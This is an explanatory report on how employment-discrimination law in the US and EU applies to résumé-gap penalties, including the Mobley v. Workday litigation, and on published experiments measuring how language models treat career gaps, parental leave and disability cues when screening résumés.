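Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A recruiter who rejects mothers with résumé gaps but accepts fathers with the same gaps is committing disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact requires no intent and is the more likely claim against a rule that treats every gap alike.

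A correlation with a protected trait does not prove intent to discriminate. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a case about age, the Supreme Court held that an employer who acts on an employee's years of service does not necessarily act on age, even though the two are correlated. The Court left open whether an employer discriminates by age when it uses such a fact because it assumes the employees are older. The same reasoning would distinguish a firm that objects to gaps themselves from one that uses them to identify mothers.

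A disparate-impact case has three steps.

1. The applicant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity. If she can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, she may challenge the process as a whole, which matters when a learned model spreads a penalty over many features.
2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity.
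3. If it succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

An employer defending the six-month rule for payroll managers would say that tax rules change, that people out of the work fall behind, and that mistakes in pay are costly. These claims are plausible, but to prove them the employer would need evidence such as error rates among hires with and without long gaps, and published research offers little support. The rule also rejects people whose gap ended years ago, so it is a poor measure of current knowledge. Even if the employer proved its case, a short test of payroll rules would probably measure that knowledge better and reject fewer women.

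The defence is stronger where the job requires recent practice. American pilots, for example, must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. But an airline can count flights directly instead of inferring practice from résumé gaps, since a pilot may fly regularly while out of work or spend a year of unbroken employment at a desk.

### The retreat of federal enforcement

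The federal government has largely stopped bringing cases of this kind. In April 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) by executive order to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC, which enforces Title VII against private employers, also deleted its guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms. Its enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 prioritizes intentional discrimination, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*.

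On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding in an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The department says the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), the opinion treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related" and would hold employers liable only when a practice has "no plausible job-relatedness".

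That standard would almost settle the question of gaps in the employer's favor, because an employer could defend the six-month rule by pointing out that skills sometimes fade. The text of Title VII instead requires the employer to demonstrate that the rule is job-related for the position.

In a rebuttal published on 1 July, a group of former EEOC leaders argue that the opinion contradicts the statute and Supreme Court precedent, and that it relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems. As Husch Blackwell points out, the opinion neither amends Title VII nor binds the courts, and applicants and state agencies can still sue.

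The EEOC, the main agency behind the four-fifths guideline, plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, the National Law Review reports. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review, but the agency seems not to have voted on it by early December. The rescission would not change how the other agencies apply the guidelines, and courts could still use the four-fifths ratio as a rough measure, as they could any other sensible statistic.

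In October 2026 the EEOC also voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which is relevant to résumé gaps due to prison. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* describes the guidance as an outline of employers' legal duties when they use such records. An applicant can still argue under Title VII that rejecting people for prison gaps disproportionately excludes some racial groups without justification, but employers no longer have the agency's advice on how to avoid this.

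Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops testing will know less about its screener, but applicants can still sue over it.

### Age

A rule based on the longest gap in a career tends to screen out older people more often, because they have had more years in which to have one. Suppose every worker has a 3% chance each year of starting a gap of more than six months. A rule that rejects anyone who has had such a gap would pass 86% of people after five years of work and 40% after thirty. Limiting the rule to the last five years would remove this effect.

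The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over. Employers have a lighter burden under it than under Title VII, because they must show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age but need not show business necessity or that no better alternative exists. A belief that long gaps signal outdated skills might meet that test for a recent gap, but it would be harder to defend for one that ended 15 years ago.

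Courts disagree on whether applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. The federal appeals courts for the 7th and 11th Circuits have held that applicants cannot, as HR Dive notes. The federal trial court hearing *Mobley v. Workday* in California has ruled that they can and refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An older applicant's chances against the same gap rule may therefore depend on where she sues.

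### Pregnancy and disability

The Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 made discrimination over pregnancy and childbirth a form of sex discrimination under Title VII. An employer that penalizes a gap because the applicant was pregnant, while overlooking similar gaps in other applicants' résumés, breaks that law and can't defend itself by saying the gap predicts performance. If the employer penalizes every gap alike, the applicant must instead prove disparate impact.

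Leave laws offer only limited help with résumé gaps. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives covered employees up to twelve weeks of unpaid, job-protected leave. A mother who returns from this leave has no gap on her résumé because her job continued, but if she resigns in the thirteenth week, a gap begins. The newer Pregnant Workers Fairness Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for employees and applicants with limitations related to pregnancy, childbirth and related conditions. It could help an applicant who needs a different interview time, but it contains no rule about how to judge a past break. Jackson Lewis expects the EEOC to revisit its regulations under that act (*EEOC Scraps Internal Voting Procedures*).

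Disability law applies to gaps much more directly. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) prohibits selection criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" a disabled person or a class of disabled people, unless the employer shows that the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because the act protects individuals as well as classes, an applicant may be able to challenge a rule by showing that it screened her out, without a statistical comparison. If an employer rejected her under a six-month limit on gaps because she had spent nine months in cancer treatment, it would have to justify the limit for that job. It would also have to show that no reasonable adjustment would let her meet the need behind the limit. Ignoring the treatment period or giving her a skills test might be such an adjustment.

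The ADA also restricts how employers ask about gaps. Before making a job offer, an employer may ask whether an applicant can do particular tasks but not whether she has a disability. An application form that requires a reason for every gap risks leading applicants to disclose a disability.

The same law gives carers a narrow protection. An employer may not reject an applicant because of the known disability of someone she has a relationship with. If Marsh applied in the United States and a recruiter turned her down for fear that her father's condition would distract her, she might have a claim, but she probably would not if the recruiter simply disliked her 30-month gap.

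### Stay-at-home parents

Someone who leaves work to look after healthy children fits none of these categories well. *Facilitating Future Workforce Participation for Stay-at-Home Parents*, a Yale Law Journal essay, argues that American law protects parents who keep working but largely ignores those who want to return to work.

*Facilitating Future Workforce Participation for Stay-at-Home Parents* (2024) notes that Title VII does not list parental status. The nearest protection is the "sex-plus" doctrine, which covers discrimination based on sex combined with another characteristic. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), the employer hired fathers of preschool children but not mothers, and the Supreme Court treated this as sex discrimination. That reasoning does not apply when an employer rejects stay-at-home mothers and fathers alike. In *Bass v. Chemical Banking*, a married mother who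 lost a position to an unmarried woman without children could not claim sex discrimination. On one reading of the doctrine, the additional characteristic must be a fundamental right or something a person can't change, which would include being a parent but not choosing to stay at home.

This account is convincing for one recruiter rejecting one parent, but less so for a screener that applies the same rule to thousands of people. According to the essay, about a quarter of American mothers of children under 18 stay at home, against 7% of fathers. A rule that rejected all stay-at-home parents would disadvantage women far more than men, and a rejected mother could bring a disparate-impact claim without showing that the employer had treated fathers better. A stay-at-home father would have a harder time bringing such a claim, since the rule favours men overall.

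The essay proposes adding parental status to Title VII and giving employers a tax credit for hiring returning parents. An opponent it cites thinks that a ban on parental-status discrimination would add only marginally to existing sex-discrimination law. The essay also relies on Weisshaar's experiment, in which all the applicants were parents and employers preferred those who had been laid off to those who had been at home with children. It reads this result as a difference between parents and non-parents, but an employer could penalize parents for staying at home without penalizing them for being parents. To prohibit that, the law would have to protect caregiving, or the break itself.

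### Places that protect unemployed people or carers

Some American cities and states restrict discrimination against unemployed applicants. New York City prohibits employers from basing a hiring decision on an applicant's unemployment without a substantially job-related reason. Washington, D.C. has a similar ban, though employers there may consider why someone is unemployed. New Jersey's law is much weaker and mainly prohibits employers from advertising that they won't consider unemployed applicants.

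The New York and Washington laws define an unemployed person as someone who has no job, is available for work and is looking for it. They therefore protect a parent who has been at home for five years and is applying now, but not Marsh, who has had a job since October 2024, even though a longest-gap filter would reject both. An employer in New York would have to explain why current unemployment matters for the specific job, and a general belief that good workers find jobs quickly would probably not be enough.

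New York City also protects caregivers, including people who care for a minor child or for certain disabled relatives. *Facilitating Future Workforce Participation for Stay-at-Home Parents* adds that New York State's family-status law covers parents of children under 18, in employment and other settings. These laws apply most clearly to applicants who have caring duties now, and it is less certain whether they cover a penalty for care that has ended.

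The city's separate law on automated hiring tools requires a yearly bias audit, but the audit compares outcomes only by sex, race and ethnicity. A tool could pass it while rejecting every applicant with a gap for medical treatment.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California comes closest to regulating gap penalties by name. Its Civil Rights Council issued regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act on automated-decision systems in employment, which took effect on 1 October 2025. They define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected basis, and prohibit employers from using a system or selection criterion, including a proxy, that discriminates. The definition is statistical, like the first half of Datta's, and doesn't depend on why the feature predicts performance.

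The regulations do not define "closely". In the opening example, knowing that an applicant has a long gap raises the chance that the applicant is a woman from 50% to 71%. The employer's lawyer would call that a loose connection, while the applicant's would stress that the rule rejects women two and a half times as often as men. A close connection would be hard to dispute if the gap were labelled "maternity".

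An employer can still defend a criterion as job-related and necessary for the business if no equally effective alternative would do less harm. The regulations make testing for bias relevant to a claim or defence, and courts can consider the quality, recency and results of the tests and how the employer responded. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The rules cover ordinary data processing as well as machine learning, so they also apply to a six-month gap filter written by a recruiter.

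California's privacy agency has issued a second set of rules. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in hiring must tell applicants beforehand. They must also answer requests for information about how the system reached its decision and, in some cases, offer an opt-out. An applicant who requests this information could learn that a gap had counted against her, which applicants seldom learn from a rejection email.

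### Mobley v. Workday

A major American lawsuit on automated screening now includes a claim about résumé gaps. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said that employers using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. Sellers reports that, according to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's tools in the relevant period.

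The first dispute was whether a software vendor can be liable when its customers do the hiring. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* let the case against Workday continue on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age claim. It reasoned that using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen them could be a single policy affecting them all.

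A later plaintiff, Jill Hughes, raised the claim about gaps. She has asthma and has survived cancer, and she argues in her complaint that hiring algorithms can infer poor health from employment gaps, medical leave and "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss it. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability."

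In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the lawyer Elizabeth Underwood explains that the ruling rejected only Workday's argument that Hughes had no permission to add the allegations. Workday did not challenge whether they were sufficient. No court has yet decided that a gap penalty amounts to disability discrimination, or found that Workday's software penalizes gaps. Workday's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because a system that uses only qualifications and dates can still pick out people who have been ill.

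Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that, under the same order, California's anti-discrimination law can cover applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Workday can also be liable under that law even if its customers are not. Judge Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court held that an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities.

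To win, Hughes will need evidence that the tools used signs of illness and tended to screen out people like her. Rescoring her application with the gap closed would test this directly. She may not get to see Workday's own tests, though. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make the company hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it. But a company that wants credit in California for having tested its system will probably have to disclose the results.

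On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court not to let the plaintiffs sue as nationwide classes, and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's main arguments:

- Two different companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on.
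- For most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that the features scored them at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained from Workday did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants report the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

The last argument would be powerful if it rested on rejection rates, but as described it rests on plaintiffs' accounts, and most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing whether or not the employer uses AI. A better test would compare how applicants with gaps fared at the same employers before and after those employers switched a feature on. Workday's point about configuration is harder to answer, because a gap could matter a great deal at one employer and not at all at another.

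On 9 March 2027 Judge Lin will hear the plaintiffs' motion to certify the classes and Workday's motion to break up the collective. If Workday wins on both, individual applicants could still sue, but few would pay an expert to examine the screening software over one lost job.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates screening systems before anyone complains. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

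From then on, the provider of a screener must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, and examine the training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. An employer that uses the screener must assign competent people to oversee it, ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, keep the system's logs, and tell candidates that it is in use. A rejected candidate can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that seriously affects her. If a screener had learned to penalize résumé gaps, the provider would need to show that it had looked for the penalty, and the employer would need to show that a person could notice and override it.

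The act covers a ranking model that takes off a few points for a gap of more than six months, but it may not cover a knock-out filter that rejects every applicant with such a gap, because its recitals exclude systems based on rules that people alone have defined. The EU's data-protection law partly makes up for this by restricting decisions with serious effects that software makes alone, which probably include automatic rejections.

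The AI Act also doesn't define when a gap penalty is discriminatory. The EU's older equality directives cover that. Under them, a neutral rule that puts women, older people or disabled people at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer shows that the rule has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. These directives already apply, whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable.

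They may also protect carers better than American federal law does. In *Bervidi* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on indirect disability discrimination extends to an employee who cares for a disabled child. The case concerned working hours, and the court has not ruled on a past break or on care for a parent. But an applicant like Marsh could argue that a rule against long gaps puts people who care for disabled relatives at a disadvantage. The employer would then have to show why it needed to count her 30-month gap against her when she had been back in the same work for two years.

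## What language models have done with gaps in experiments

Published experiments on how language models treat résumé gaps are rare. The best known, from 2023, tested only parental leave, on models that have since been replaced. Most later studies vary names, sex or disability rather than gaps. The largest recent study to cover gaps prompted models for opinions of candidates with gaps, but didn't supply any résumés.

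### A sentence about parental leave

In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2023), Veldanda, Grob and colleagues adapted the audit study to language models. They took 334 résumés in IT, teaching and construction from a public collection and made four copies of each, with names that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. To test a career break, they added a sentence saying that the applicant had spent the past two years on maternity or paternity leave, looking after two children until they were old enough for nursery school.

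The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude a yes-or-no question: was each résumé appropriate for a given job category? Their main measure was the true-positive rate, the share of résumés from a field that get a "yes" for that field. If 90 of 100 teachers' résumés get a "yes" without the leave sentence and 80 get one with it, the rate falls by ten percentage points.

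GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference between women's résumés with and without the sentence. The table gives the differences for the other models, including some that Veldanda and colleagues covered in an appendix. Figures in bold are statistically significant.

| Difference in true-positive rate, in points | IT | Teaching | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, first version | **5.8** | 6.4 | **15.2** |
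| Claude 2 | **17.1** | **13.5** | 6.0 |
| Bard | 0.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2, smaller version | 1.8 | **5.8** | **5.3** |
| Llama 2, larger version | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Claude treated mothers who mentioned leave less favorably. The pattern changed even between two versions of the same product, with construction showing the largest difference in the first version and the smallest in the second.

Veldanda and colleagues also ran Bard and the first Claude on all 24 fields in the collection. Claude's difference was significant in 19 of them. It ranged from 0.9 points in human resources to 44.4 in automobile jobs, with a median of about 9. Bard's difference was significant in eight fields and had a median between 5 and 6. In accounting, the field closest to Helen Marsh's payroll work, the differences were 1.3 points for Claude and 2.6 for Bard, and neither was significant.

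NYU's announcement of the study, *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring*, refers to AI in general, but the clearest penalty came from one company's models. The study doesn't completely rule out a penalty from GPT-3.5, because each comparison had only 200 to 240 résumés on each side, and a drop of three or four points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The true-positive rate also understates how strongly the first Claude responded to the sentence. Across all résumés, including those from the wrong field, the share of "yes" answers fell by 18 to 24 points. Most of the lost "yes" answers were for people from other fields, for whom "no" was correct, so they did not count as harm.

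### A stated reason and a bare gap

The leave sentence included the length of the break, its cause, the fact that it was still going on, and the fact that the applicant had two small children. A bare gap is just two dates some distance apart, so a model has to compare them to detect the break and can infer the cause only from the rest of the résumé.

A model that penalizes the sentence could therefore be responding to motherhood, young children at home, current unemployment or the mention of private matters on a résumé. Veldanda and colleagues describe adding the sentence but not changing any job dates, so the model could also be responding to a contradiction, such as a résumé that shows someone in a current job who had also spent two years at home.

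They found some support for the idea that the disclosure itself can count against an applicant. They asked Alpaca, a small open model, to complete a statement that a résumé was unsuitable "because", then picked out the words that became much more likely when the résumé mentioned leave. Some completions included the objection that this information was "not relevant to the job and could be seen as a liability". An applicant facing that objection might do better not to explain the break. However, the prompt already included the judgment that the résumé was unsuitable, and the objection appeared only some of the time, so this is weak evidence about how a model would decide.

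Neither a statement about current maternity leave nor an unexplained gap closely tests how a model would treat Marsh. She gives a reason for her break, but it concerns her father, and the break ended more than two years ago.

### Fitting a category and winning an interview

Judging whether a résumé suits a job category is also much easier than choosing whom to interview. Any competent payroll supervisor belongs in accounting, and every one of them can get a "yes". Suppose a model would score Marsh at 84 without her break and 81 with it, and answers "yes" for any score above 60. The answer would be "yes" either way, so the category question would not reveal the penalty. If the model had to choose between her and another applicant with a score of 84, she would lose because of the break.

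Close choices between candidates may be common. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that models do not reliably decline to choose when they rank equally qualified candidates. A preference too slight to change a yes-or-no decision could therefore decide who ranks first.

The form of the answer affects the results even when qualifications differ. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and asked for judgements in six forms, including pass or fail, a numerical score and a choice between two people. Scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. If the same is true of gaps, an experiment that asks for yes-or-no answers will tend to miss small penalties that would show up in a score.

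### Breaks in summaries

Veldanda and colleagues also asked the models for a brief summary of each résumé that kept the information most important for employment. GPT-3.5 kept the leave statement in 23% to 65% of its summaries, depending on the field and the applicant's name. Bard produced no summary for 18% to 49% of the résumés that mentioned leave, and it kept the statement in 28% to 48% of the summaries it did produce. For IT and teaching, Claude kept the statement in 28% to 60% of its summaries.

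All three models mentioned leave most often for teachers. GPT-3.5 also kept the statement about leave more often for applicants with White-sounding names than for those with Black-sounding names, in all three fields and for both sexes. A recruiter who read only the summaries would learn about only some applicants' breaks, for reasons unrelated to the breaks.

When the models judged summaries instead of full résumés, the leave statement no longer made a significant difference. Veldanda and colleagues suggest that summaries make it easier for a model to pick out what is relevant. The result may also be partly due to many summaries leaving out the statement. The researchers found little evidence of bias in the summaries that kept it, but that sample was fairly small.

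### Disability cues and attempts at repair

Someone who explains a gap by illness may disclose a disability. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, tested how GPT-4 responded to signs of disability, though not to gaps. They took the CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science, and added a disability-related leadership award, scholarship, panel appearance and student organisation membership. Different versions of the CV referred to depression, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or disability in general.

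GPT-4 ranked each version ten times against the same CV without the four items, for a real student-researcher post at a software company. The longer CVs listed more achievements, and the researchers had checked that extra awards unrelated to disability did no harm. GPT-4 was still biased against the longer CVs, by an amount that varied with the disability. Its explanations included direct and indirect prejudice against disabled people. The experiment used only one CV and one job, so although it is good evidence of bias, it is a poor guide to how large the bias is elsewhere.

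Glazko and colleagues then instructed a customized GPT-4 to use knowledge of disability justice when reviewing CVs and to avoid assumptions about people's abilities. This reduced the bias. They call the process training, but it changed only the written instructions, not the underlying model, so an employer could do the same without programming.

A general instruction may reduce the effect of career gaps much less than the effect of pregnancy. In one test, Veldanda and colleagues added to the prompt that the employer offered equal opportunities. Without this statement, the first Claude's true-positive rate differed by 28 points in IT, 30 in teaching and 45 in construction when a résumé said that the applicant was pregnant. With the statement, those differences fell to 2, 5 and 4 points. The difference for maternity leave fell from 5.8 to 3.3 points in IT and from 6.4 to 2.0 in teaching, but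 only from 15.2 to 14.3 in construction. When résumés from every field were counted, the effect of leave in construction grew from 20 points to 32. The model may have associated equal opportunity more readily with pregnancy, which many discrimination laws name, than with time away from work.

Other attempts to reduce bias have had mixed results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions failed once the prompts included realistic hiring details.

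Newer models still penalize disability on average, but apparently less than employers do. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates in 177 occupations. Each résumé stated whether the candidate had a disability. Twenty of the models had been through post-training, which teaches a raw model to follow instructions and human preferences. On average, these 20 chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical ones, although some favoured the disabled candidates. In past audit studies, employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive replies.

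In matched pairs of models, post-training made the disability penalty about two and a half times as large. Wang and colleagues link this to the training data. In the one model family whose data they could inspect, fewer safety examples mentioned disability than sex or race, and fewer still contained arguments for disabled people's equality. The researchers did not count mentions of career breaks, which may be even rarer because few people regard such breaks as a matter of equality.

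Their experiment also included candidates whose résumés had no work-experience section. Post-training introduced a further penalty for women, Black people and disabled people in this group, lowering their relative odds of selection by 5% to 7%. A missing section leaves out much more than a gap does, but the result raises the possibility that a model fills in missing evidence with assumptions about the applicant's sex, race or health. It might do the same with an unexplained gap.

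### Why the 2023 results are out of date

The direction of bias has changed between generations of models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of candidate profiles identical except for the name, and asked whether to invite each person to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points and male names by 1.9. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White-sounding or male names, and most significantly favoured Black-sounding or female ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no measurable difference by race or gender.

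Veldanda and colleagues found no significant racial or sex difference in GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues attribute such results to differences between the résumés in the earlier study, but that study gave every résumé all four kinds of name. Sample size is a more likely reason, because Gao and colleagues compared 24,024 pairs for race alone, enough to detect a two-point difference that a few hundred résumés would be too few to detect.

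The direction of the difference can also depend on what the models are asked. Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of the same résumés. Every model estimated higher average salaries for the male versions, by about 1% to 3%, though part of the difference came from adjectives and other wording the researchers had added.

None of this shows whether newer models treat gaps better or worse than the old ones did. It does mean that Claude's penalty for maternity leave in 2023 and GPT-3.5's better result are not evidence of how current Claude and OpenAI models treat gaps.

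### Unexplained gaps

A student project at the University of Illinois seems to be the only published test of bare gaps. *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening* (Moone, 2026) describes the project. Shatakshi Bhatnagar, a master's student in business analytics, helped a consulting firm build a language-model tool that matched résumés to jobs, then led a team that tested such a model for hidden biases.

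The team wrote 20 job descriptions, in fields from marketing to cloud security, and five versions of a résumé for each. One was the baseline. The others had an unexplained gap of one or two years, different language, more or less prestigious employers and universities, or extra keywords copied from the job description. The model clearly penalized the gaps, and Bhatnagar described this penalty as strong and consistent. The model also penalized the extra keywords, but language and prestige made no significant difference.

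This is the most relevant result for an applicant who gives no explanation, but the evidence is thin. With five versions for each of 20 jobs, only about 20 résumés had gaps. Moone does not name the model, give the size of the penalty, or report whether the résumés with gaps also showed less total experience. If the team made room for a gap by shortening a job, the model may have been responding partly to the lost experience. The article also says qualified people are eliminated before anyone sees their applications, but the experiment measured scores, and whether a lower score eliminates anyone depends on the employer's cut-off.

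No published experiment seems to have tested how language models respond to a prison gap or to different lengths of unemployment, or whether they treat a current gap differently from a past one. The comparison between current and past gaps matters most to Marsh.

Bias audits, like the one New York City requires, usually focus on protected traits, so they may not provide this missing evidence. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, that uses language models to write matched résumés. The résumés differ in signs of sex, age, place of residence, language or disability, but not in gaps.

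### What ten models answered about gaps

The evidence on models' opinions is much more extensive. Guey and colleagues gave ten models the statement that a candidate with an employment gap performs as well on the job as one without, and also the opposite statement. The models had to answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Every model received each statement 30 times in each of 12 languages.

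The researchers converted the answers to scores between −2 and +2, and reversed the sign for the second statement so that a positive score always means the answer favours people with gaps. The overall score is the average of the two.

| Model | Agreement that they perform as well | Rejection of the claim that they don't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +1.71 | +1.85 | +1.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.35 | +1.73 | +1.54 |
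| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.86 | +1.12 | +0.99 |
| Mistral Large | +0.85 | +1.03 | +0.94 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.61 | +1.05 | +0.83 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | +0.47 | +0.88 | +0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.21 | +1.27 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.50 | +0.35 | +0.42 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | −0.01 | +0.78 | +0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.10 | +0.78 | +0.34 |

In every language, all ten models leaned towards the view that people with gaps perform as well as others. But Qwen3, GLM and DeepSeek rejected the claim that people with gaps perform worse without endorsing the claim that they perform equally well. That is reasonable, since research has not settled the question. GPT-5.2 almost always agreed strongly that they perform equally well, which goes further than the evidence, so a higher score in this table does not mean better judgement.

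The statements also didn't specify the length or cause of the gap. A model could agree with a statement when the gap is a six-month job search and disagree when it is ten years away from a surgical career, and Guey and colleagues' test would not reveal the difference.

### Why opinions and decisions can diverge

A model's favourable answer to a general statement about gaps is weak evidence of how it would score an application. The statement mentions only the gap, and the socially acceptable answer is easy to recognize. On a résumé, the gap is one detail among dozens, and nothing indicates that fairness is in question. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bai and others in which models passed explicit tests of bias but still showed stereotypes when they compared two candidates.

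Drawing attention to a gap can also change how people respond to it, though not always in the applicant's favour. One example may be the penalty for past unemployment that appeared only in laboratory experiments.

A screening model usually has to judge more than whether people with gaps work as well as others. Suppose an employer advertises for a payroll manager with at least 12 years' experience and asks a model how well each applicant meets the requirements. Marsh falls three months short because of her break, so the model could mark her down even if it rates people with gaps as equally good workers. Asking a model to pick the people a recruiter would want to interview could have a similar effect, because a model that has learned from text about recruiters' dislike of gaps may reproduce that dislike in its predictions.

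The divergence can also favour the applicant. A model that gave an unfavourable opinion of gaps might do Marsh no harm if it failed to detect hers or was given a summary that omitted it.

Asking a model to explain its decision will not reliably reveal why it rejected a candidate with a gap. Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions often diverged from the reasons they gave. A rejection for "limited experience" could reflect the missing months of work, a penalty for the gap itself, or neither. Testing the same model on both general statements about gaps and matched résumés with and without a gap would be a more direct check, but no published study seems to have done this.

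## How a language-model screener should reason about an interrupted career

Anyone building a language-model screener has to decide whether to hide résumé gaps from the model, let the model weigh them as weak evidence, or let them count only when they affect whether the candidate meets a stated job requirement, such as a current licence or recent use of a tool.

### Hiding gaps from the model

A screener cannot penalize a gap it isn't shown. Fath, Larrick and Soll (2023) make this argument about human recruiters in *Encouraging self-blinding in hiring*, where they recommend blinding, or limiting evaluators to information that is relevant to the job and unlikely to bias them. They cite a study of the software site GitHub in which project leaders accepted changes from male outsiders more often than from female outsiders when they could tell the developer's sex, but accepted the women's changes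 more often when they couldn't.

Kristal and colleagues apply similar reasoning to gaps. They suspect that employers compare applicants with an "ideal worker" who starts young and works full-time for decades without a break. An applicant with a gap doesn't fit that ideal and seems less experienced, even if the gap has no bearing on how well they work.

Hiding information can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, evaluated a French programme that randomly sent participating firms either anonymous or named résumés. Firms that received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. This was partly because the firms had volunteered and were not typical, and partly because anonymity stopped recruiters from making allowances for weak points in a résumé in light of the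 candidate's background.

A builder could repeat that mistake with Helen Marsh, the payroll supervisor who once took a 30-month break. If the builder deleted her line about caring for her father because it is private family information, but left the dates, her explained gap would become an unexplained one.

### Weighing gaps as weak evidence

The case for letting the model weigh gaps is that even weak evidence improves decisions slightly on average. A language model can give less weight to a break that ended two years ago, and it can respond to combinations of circumstances that the rule writers didn't foresee.

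The weight a model gives a gap is hard to set or check. An instruction to "give gaps little weight" contains no number, and a model's scores can change for much smaller reasons than a gap. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in five forms, including bullet points, prose, AI-polished text and text with parser-style layout errors. Six small open models scored each version separately.

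Changing the wording or layout altered between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons between candidates, depending on the model. The most accurate model preferred the stronger candidate in 78% of pairs, but such changes altered 30% of its comparisons. These figures include changes between a tie and a preference, and larger models may be more consistent. Still, a model this sensitive to presentation is unlikely to apply a one-point deduction for a gap with any precision.

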